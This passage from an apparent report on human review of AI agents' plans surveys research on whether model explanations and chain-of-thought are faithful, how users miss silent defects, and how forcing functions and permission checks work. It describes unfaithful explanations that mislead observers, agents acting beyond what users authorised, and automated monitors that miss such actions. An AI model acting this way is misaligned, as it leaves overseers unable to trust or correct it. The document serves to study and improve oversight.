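The agent that cancelled a job by its name was following a rule the user never saw. Asking an agent to add its reasons to the plan would help only if those reasons match what it does.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer about a patient who differed in one or two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the value of the explanation is:

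(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If the observers get 70% right without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of their errors (0.09 / 0.30). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. Their explanations were more informative than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about how they reach their answers.

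But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who had approved the stated principle would have wrongly expected it to continue straight again.

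Other tests examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They commonly put a hint in the question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint was often below 20%. It also cites a 2026 evaluation in which 12 open-weight models scored between 40% and 90% for faithfulness, and training method mattered more than model size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were much more faithful than non-reasoning models, though the test used only one kind of hint. These results vary too much for a single percentage to describe how far a model's stated reasoning can be trusted.

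Developers' disclosures do not settle the matter. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that no leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests. It quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for spotting bad behaviour. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in more powerful models.

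None of these experiments tested an agent's plan, which must describe actions but need not explain them. Their results matter most when a user approves a step because the agent has explained why it is safe. A person reviewing a plan has little to go on except the agent's prose, whereas Anthropic's automated check of Claude Code's actions looks only at the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the company added the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

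### Whether people notice the error later

If the plan does not reveal an error, the user may still catch it in the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programming study described earlier, each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke one of the task's written requirements. The requirements were sound, so these tasks resemble a good plan that the agent carried out badly.

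Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but each group had only six or seven people.

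Most of the failures did not come from a lack of checking.

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| **Did more than run the supplied checks** | 65 |
| **Tested something related to the requirements** | 40 |
| **Produced evidence of the defect** | 35 |
| **Recognised the defect** | 30 |
| **Fixed it** | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the code was meant to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. So people needed an idea of what might be wrong before their checking could help.

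A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Users of a web-browsing agent had similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that lets people edit its plan beforehand and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

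In the first study, one of the tasks participants gave the agent was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. The agent made both assumptions while reading the website, so a plan to look up and compare the ticket prices would not have included them.

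Participants in the second study judged finished answers using different summaries. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A user who approves a plan relies on a similar impression of the process.

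The third study compared the agent's ordinary record of its steps with a version that added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new version. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the new version, people found errors faster, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so the differences in speed and confidence are uncertain.

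People might do better if they watch the agent work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people complete eight tasks themselves and oversee eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Each website had one manipulative feature, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

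People using the agent avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone, and did worse on two. Both groups avoided the other four every time. Much of the improvement came from the agent, Operator, which in earlier tests without a supervisor had avoided 11 kinds by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The people overseeing it avoided those five between 25% and 82% of the time. On four of the five, they still did better than people working alone.

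Oversight also narrowed people's attention. The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside its actions, and some participants relied on the text alone. Others looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Many participants avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study cannot show how often this caution would stop a harmless task.

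### More specific plans

An agent can prevent some of these errors by looking things up before it writes the plan. A read-only search of the cluster would let it replace "find the user's job" with the job's number, name and owner. A user who saw a colleague's name there would probably object. Listing the supposed duplicates in the folder plan would serve the same purpose.

Even a specific plan cannot include facts that emerge only after the agent has started making changes, and it may be out of date as soon as somebody edits the folder. It is also longer than a general one, and a worker faced with 41 pairs of file names may skim them. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that the agent's detailed text was wordy and repetitive.

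The detail is useful only if the agent follows the plan. Oota and colleagues also tested software that runs the steps of a plan itself instead of leaving the model to follow them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent completed 48% of household chores when the plan was only advice and 56% when the software ran a fixed plan. Letting the model revise the rest of the plan after each step raised this to 63%, and trying several plans and keeping the best result raised it to 92%.

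The more successful versions are harder to combine with plan review. A user who approved the original steps has not approved the revised ones, and although an agent can try several plans in a simulated kitchen, it cannot do that with the only copy of a folder. Following a fixed plan would not have protected the colleague's job either, because the agent would still have listed the jobs, picked the wrong one and cancelled it in the approved order.

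### A fresh review when the plan changes

Software could also stop an agent before it departs from its plan and ask the user to approve the new version. Magentic-UI's users liked it when the agent adapted to problems, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that some wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Showing only the change would shorten the review and make it obvious what a forcing question should ask about. If the signed contract will not open and the agent proposes to delete it and keep the draft, the worker can judge that one proposal more easily than a whole new plan.

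Deciding which changes need a review is harder. If every change needed approval, an agent that revises its plan after each step would ask constantly, and people pay less attention to repeated requests. A narrower rule might require new approval only before the agent acts on something outside the approved list, uses access that the user did not give it, or takes a new kind of action, such as sending a file outside the company. The agent that looked for other credentials would have triggered this rule.

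The software would have to apply the rule to the agent's actions, because an agent that drifts from its plan may not announce a new one. A vague plan gives the software little to compare those actions with. If two people cannot agree on whether an agent has followed its plan, software will also have trouble detecting when the agent departs from it.

Requiring a fresh review when the plan changes does not catch errors that occur under an unchanged plan. The agent picked the colleague's job while following the approved steps, and the current budget disappeared because the folder had changed. Software could catch the budget error by recording the state of the files at approval and asking for approval again if anyone has since edited a file that the plan affects. This check would not catch the job error, because the colleague's job was already there at approval.

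### Checks before irreversible steps

A permission prompt just before a deletion appears after the agent has chosen its target, so it can include details that the plan could not, as in "Cancel ranker-test-2, started by Priya?" Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm something, such as an order. But people can examine an action and still miss the problem, as the results for the five manipulations that Operator had tended to ask about show. The researchers recommend that a confirmation show what the agent inspected and which options it considered. For the job, the prompt would name the owner and list the other close matches.

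A user's approval of a plan should not count as approval of the specific target the agent acts on. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its automated check had let through, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared version. A person who approved a plan ten minutes earlier could make the same mistake, because "cancel the job" sounds like something they have already agreed to.

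These checks also depend on knowing which steps are irreversible. Deleting a file is an obvious example. Renaming hundreds of files is easy to undo only if someone has kept a list of the old names. Some harmful mistakes involve no irreversible action by the agent. The aquarium agent only had to read web pages and do arithmetic, but a family that trusted its answer could have bought the wrong tickets.

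A check on each deletion would not show the worker that the plan lacks a backup, because no prompt appears for a step the agent never takes. A hard stop could block any deletion until the software verifies, without asking the worker, that a backup exists.

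## Choosing which plans to check and how to force the check

Software can confirm that a backup exists without taking any of the worker's time. But a person has to review at least some plans, because software can't detect that the legal team still needs an old contract. Every forced check takes time and attention, so it is worth having only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than that loss.

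### Why people skip checks

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people already make a rough version of this calculation, often without being aware of it. They weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from getting it right, and accept the answer if checking doesn't seem worthwhile. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and designers can reduce it by making checks easier or more rewarding.

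The researchers ran five studies with a total of 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

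| Change | Size of maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted route instead of no explanation** | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| **Highlighted route instead of written directions** | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| **Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze** | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

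These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They are probably in log-odds, which would mean that someone who followed half of the wrong suggestions when offered a one-cent bonus would follow about 28% of them when offered 50 cents.

The highlighted route clearly helped only in the large mazes. A small maze takes about as much effort to solve as to check, but tracing a line through a large one is much easier than solving it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them also took a lot of effort. When the route turned blue at the point where it crossed a wall, people followed none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw that version.

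In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits on a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits on a maze that also had an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. People seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more effort, though the sums were tiny, with 100 credits worth at most ten cents.

This is good evidence that effort and reward affect whether people check, at least in a game where a careful check always reveals the mistake, which isn't true of plans. The analysis of the bonus covers only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people who were paid more also rejected more correct ones.

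Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it harder to rely on the AI. If so, some of them should be weak. Suppose the "approve" button stays grey for 30 seconds. The worker can then do a 30-second check without losing any time, but a check that requires opening 40 files is still nearly as unattractive as before. A question that the worker can answer by typing "none" adds only a second or two to approving blindly. Showing the worker which supposed duplicates have different contents should do more, because it makes the check itself easier.

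Easy checks are not always enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance remained. Some people checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warmer.

People may also copy one another's checking habits. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people are influenced by whether others check the AI's work. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, making checks easier did not reduce the harm from misplaced reliance. Making other people's checks highly visible led almost everyone to check, while making unchecked use visible had the opposite effect. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but an office could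 easily test them, for example by displaying which colleagues had opened the list of files before approving a plan.

### What a forced check is worth

The same reasoning gives a formula for the average net benefit of forcing a check on a plan:

p × D × L − (1 − p) × F × R − T

- p is the share of plans that are faulty.
- D is the rise in the detection rate when the check is forced.
- L is the loss averted by catching a faulty plan.
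- F is the rise in the share of sound plans that users wrongly reject.
- R is the cost of each wrong rejection.
- T is the cost of the user's time.

Nobody has measured D and F for agents' plans. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on changing the ingredients of meals gives D = 0.19 and, by the earlier calculation, F = 0.05. If we ignore the user's time (T = 0) and treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad (L = R), the benefit is zero when 0.19p = 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 0.05 / 0.24 = 0.21. Forcing the check is then worthwhile only if more than about 21% of plans are faulty.

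An agent whose plans are faulty that often would be barely usable. If only 2% of its plans are faulty, L has to be more than about 13 times R, since (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.19) ≈ 13. If replanning after rejecting a sound plan takes the worker five minutes, forcing is worthwhile once a faulty plan does more than about an hour's worth of damage. Losing a signed contract from the shared folder could easily do that much.

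The time users spend answering the question affects the result more than wrong rejections do. With these figures, wrong rejections waste an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 minutes per plan, or about 15 seconds, whereas a question might take 30 seconds to answer. The table shows how much damage a faulty plan must do, on average, before forcing the check is worthwhile, if 2% of plans are faulty and a wrong rejection wastes five minutes.

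| Rise in detection (D) | No time cost | 30 seconds per plan | 2 minutes per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.19** | 1.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| **0.10** | 2.0 hours | 6.2 hours | 18.7 hours |
| **0.05** | 4.1 hours | 12.4 hours | 37.4 hours |

The lower rows are probably more realistic. A plan reviewer only has to reject a faulty plan, and by that measure the gain in the meal experiment was 16 points for the ingredient and 4 points for the complete decision. Faulty plans would also be rarer than the AI's mistakes were in that experiment, which makes them easier to miss.

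L is an average over all faulty plans, including those with trivial faults such as a badly named file. If only one faulty plan in ten does any real damage, that damage has to be ten times the figure in the table, or about 33 hours of work instead of 3.3, to justify the check. A lost contract might do that much damage.

The formula is an illustration rather than a forecast, and F is its least certain number because the difference it is based on could be due to chance. If forcing causes no wrong rejections, the 21% threshold disappears, and a 30-second question with D = 0.19 saves more time than it takes once a faulty plan would do more than about 2.2 hours of damage.

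A company could replace these borrowed figures with its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. (Avijit Ghosh is not the Ahana Ghosh who led the experiment on writing plans.) The company could then measure D by comparing users who had to answer a question with users who did not. To measure F, it would also need plans that someone had confirmed were sound. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

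### Four techniques applied to plans

Each technique below has some support from medicine or from research on AI advice, but only the question about assumptions has been tested directly on AI-written plans.

| Technique | Predicted effect | Strength of the evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stating limits and success criteria before seeing the plan** | Users notice missing steps and forbidden actions, but may reject sound plans that differ from what they had in mind | Limited. Forcing designs, including one in which people answered first, helped in the meal experiment, but a trial with doctors found no clear advantage in answering first | Users delegated the task to avoid this work |
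| **A delay** | Users have time to think about the request if the delay comes before the plan, but gain little if it comes afterwards | Mixed. Wrong-patient orders fell after hospitals added a short pause and a click, but slower responses did not help people find rare targets | Users do something else while they wait |
| **A question about assumptions** | Users look at steps that they would otherwise skim | Weak. In the one experiment on plans, the question did not do significantly better than a "Proceed" button | Someone has to write a good question for each plan, and an AI may repeat its own misunderstanding |
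| **Typing the target of an irreversible action** | Users catch an action aimed at the wrong file, account or person, but not a bad rule for choosing targets | Strong for hospital orders, where a large randomised trial found a clear benefit. Untested for agents | Users can copy the name from the screen, and the plan may not name the target |

Having the reviewer type the target is the best candidate for immediate use. It takes a few seconds, and software can require it only for actions where a mistake would be serious.

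The question about assumptions could catch a wider range of faults if someone found a version that worked. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. Their question is about the user's own decision, whereas Ghosh and colleagues asked about the assumptions behind a step of the plan. The worker might answer, "That two files with the same name are the same file," and then see the problem. The worker might also write "that the agent knows what it's doing", which would be honest but wouldn't help them find the fault.

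Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several mechanisms together because no single one is likely to be sufficient. This makes sense if the mechanisms catch different faults, as typing a target and asking about a missing backup would. Simply adding questions is less promising, since asking two was not clearly better than asking one in the experiment on writing plans.

### Why answering first is hard

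Having the worker answer first is the most direct way to get an independent opinion, but it conflicts with the reason for using an agent. A worker who asks an agent to tidy a folder is trying to avoid deciding what counts as a duplicate and which files to archive. If the software makes the worker settle those questions first, the worker has done much of the thinking before the agent starts.

People also find it hard to say what they want in advance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers could not always tell beforehand how much detail an agent needed. An agent's work could fail to meet requirements they thought obvious, such as security or ease of maintenance, unless they spelled them out. One developer compared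 writing a coherent prompt to constructing a story, and complained of having to do it in about 15 seconds.

Even so, many of these developers planned a good deal. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code to show the agent what to do. Another had learned to stay involved after agents made conflicting technical decisions, hours apart, in different parts of a project.

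The developers accepted this work because they expected it to save them from reviewing and fixing code afterwards. An office worker may not expect the same benefit from planning how to tidy a folder. These developers are also used to writing specifications, and if they struggle to say what they want, most other people will probably find it harder.

Limits and success criteria are easier to write than a plan. The worker can write "delete nothing that anyone has signed" without deciding how to find duplicates, and "everyone can still open the current budget" without knowing how the agent will arrange the files. Two or three such lines might take a minute to write. Comparing the plan with them takes less effort than judging it from scratch, so the cost-benefit account predicts that more people would do it.

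If the software shows the answers to the agent, the agent should write fewer faulty plans, which lowers p. Hiding them until the plan is finished gives the worker an independent standard for judging it, which raises D. The worker could get some of both benefits by sharing the limits, which are dangerous to withhold, and keeping back one or two success criteria as a test. Nobody seems to have tried this in an experiment.

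Reusing the limits in later tasks would spread the effort of writing them over many plans. Some of the developers did this. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions and called it their most important asset. Saved limits are often good rules for the agent, but they no longer force anyone to check, because limits that a worker wrote in March do not make the worker think about a plan in October.

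### Every plan or only some

Forcing a check on every plan is simple and doesn't require software to recognise which plans are risky. But users then spend most of their reviewing time on harmless plans, and people attend less to a question the more often they see it.

Suppose an agent produces 100 plans. Ten delete shared files, and a fault in one of these would set work back 20 hours. The other 90 only rename files, and a fault would set work back ten minutes. In both groups 5% of plans are faulty, the forced question takes 30 seconds, and D, F and R are the same as before. The question saves an average of 10.7 minutes on each plan that deletes files and wastes an average of 0.6 minutes on each of the others. Asking it for every plan saves 49 minutes in total, while asking it only for deletions saves 107 minutes.

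Rearranging the formula shows how faulty an agent's plans have to be before a check is worth forcing:

p > (F × R + T) / (D × L + F × R)

With the same figures, if a plan could destroy ten hours of work, the question is worth asking when the chance of a fault is above about 0.7%. If only half an hour of work is at risk, the chance has to be above about 13%. The software therefore needs some estimate of both the work at risk and the chance of a fault.

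The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already adjusted their effort to the stakes. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Another, working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to explain exactly how the code worked.

But some of them checked least when the code was unfamiliar. One developer usually trusted the model about software libraries they didn't know. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Forcing these developers to answer a question would do little good, because D is small when the user can't judge the answer, and a colleague who knew the language would help more.

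At least five of the developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, so checking the plan partly replaced reviewing the code. If that habit is common, a plan that isn't checked carefully at first may not be checked carefully later. Agents also often depart from their plans, so even a careful check of the plan does not make up for skipping the code review.

#### Reversibility

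Software can often check whether an action is reversible more easily than it can estimate how much the action matters. If the shared drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, L falls from the value of the contract to the time it takes to restore the file, provided that someone notices the deletion in time. An agent that makes a backup first therefore removes much of the need for a forced check. The worker can spend that time checking steps that a backup cannot undo, such as sending the files to someone outside the company.

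The type of action alone is a poor guide to risk. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command is often easier to audit than a click, but one command can affect far more files. The software has to assess risk by what the click or command will do.

Reversibility is also too broad a test by itself. An agent can't unsend an email, but most emails are harmless, and if the agent asked a serious question before sending each one, people would soon answer without thinking. A better rule would combine reversibility with stakes, for example by asking only when an email has an attachment and goes to someone outside the company.

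#### Uncertainty

Another approach is to check where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for deciding when an agent should pause and ask the user to confirm its work. They first watched eight people use agents. The participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

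The model estimates how long each part of this process takes and how likely each step is to be right. It assumes that an error spoils every later step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and the later ones 85% to 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

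Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

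The large time saving for early errors supports reviewing the plan, since a misunderstanding in the plan is about as early as an error can be. But the saving depends on how often the agent fails. The researchers set the agent's chance of success at 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would complete only about a third of the tasks without an error. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Current agents do better on tasks like these, so there is less time to save.

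The model also assumes that people find the error whenever they check. In the first part of the study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, even though the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes. The model includes no harm other than lost time, and it assumes that the agent can redo any step that went wrong. This is true if the agent puts the wrong item in a shopping cart, but not if it deletes the only signed copy of a contract. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

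Users are not good at guessing which tasks need checking. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and expected few interruptions, although agents often failed at it. The agent's own confidence is not a safe guide either. One developer interviewed estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons for an action 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. Records of how often the agent has failed at similar tasks would be better, and Zhou and colleagues propose updating the estimate for each step as users correct the agent. This works for common tasks, but few agents will have a record for more specific ones, such as tidying a particular folder.

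#### Plans without a question

Selective checking has a drawback that the formula leaves out. If the software shows a question only for risky plans, users may take the absence of a question as a sign that a plan is safe. The students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly missed events that the automated aid had not announced. A plan to "consolidate old versions" may delete as many files as a plan to "delete duplicates", but software that searches for the word "delete" would show a question only for the second.

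Two changes would reduce this risk. The software could decide whether to ask by working out which files the plan would affect, instead of reading the plan's wording. It could also ask about a small random sample of the other plans, which would show how often the selection misses a fault. This would take far less time than asking about every plan.

### Doing the task and overseeing the agent

Even when a check is well chosen, the user has to do two jobs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use agents have to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and anticipating the consequences. They have to work from a large amount of text, which the agent produces faster than they can read it.

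The two jobs conflict because approving the plan brings the office worker closer to a tidy folder, while questioning it delays the work. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step. The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work, and most said they never actively looked at an agent's reasoning.

Skipping a check may also benefit one person and harm another. The worker finishes sooner, but the legal team suffers if the contract disappears. A worker who checks only when it is worthwhile for them will check too little from the company's point of view, even if they weigh their own gains and losses correctly. A forcing function can make the worker stop, but it doesn't give them a reason to care about the legal team's contract.

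Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents gradually destroys the skills that oversight requires. They draw on an old argument that operators of automated systems who rarely need to intervene become less able to do so. Much of their evidence on AI comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that reviewing plans makes people worse at reviewing them. The conflict between the two jobs would exist even if nobody's skills declined.

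Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a risk, though they have not observed it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly could teach agents to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. A company could guard against this by training on whether a plan turned out well instead of whether the user approved it.

They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. They therefore recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dropping targets that reward users for how much work they approve.

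Their most useful proposal for plan review is to separate the roles, so that the person who checks the output does not benefit from its approval. Doing this for every plan would take a lot of time, and a reviewer who did not make the request may not know what it was for. Asking the legal team about its own files would take less time and still separate the roles, since the team gains little from a quick approval. The team's time also counts towards T, so the agent should send it only those files.
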